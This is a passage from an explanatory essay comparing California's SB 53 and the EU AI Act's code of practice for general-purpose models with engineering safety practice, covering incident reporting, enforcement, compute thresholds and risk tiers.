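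*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also directly links frontier frameworks to the engineering standards. According to the legislature's summary, a large developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The law does not require developers to follow any standard, but a developer that ignores a relevant one now has to explain itself publicly. It adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, which is close to how engineers choose a safety integrity level.

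Other parts of the law are further from engineering practice. Legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. Safety engineers also try to learn from near misses, such as a driverless car entering a closed lane without hitting anybody. Near misses matter even more for catastrophes, because there may be no smaller accident to learn from.

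Enforcement is also weaker than it is for driverless cars, whose makers need a permit from California's DMV. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The fines could also encourage developers to make vague promises, because the state can measure whether a developer has kept jailbreaks below 1% but not whether it has kept a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

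The European Union relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power an even rougher proxy for risk than capability, but a useful first filter because it is easy to measure. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

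The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must explain that judgement to the AI Office in a report on the model. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also use estimates of risk, so the chapter allows the combination that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

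SB 53's duties began in January 2026, and the AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from August. Neither law sets a tolerable yearly probability of catastrophe, so a developer that wanted to calculate how often its misuse filter can be allowed to fail would have to choose that probability itself.
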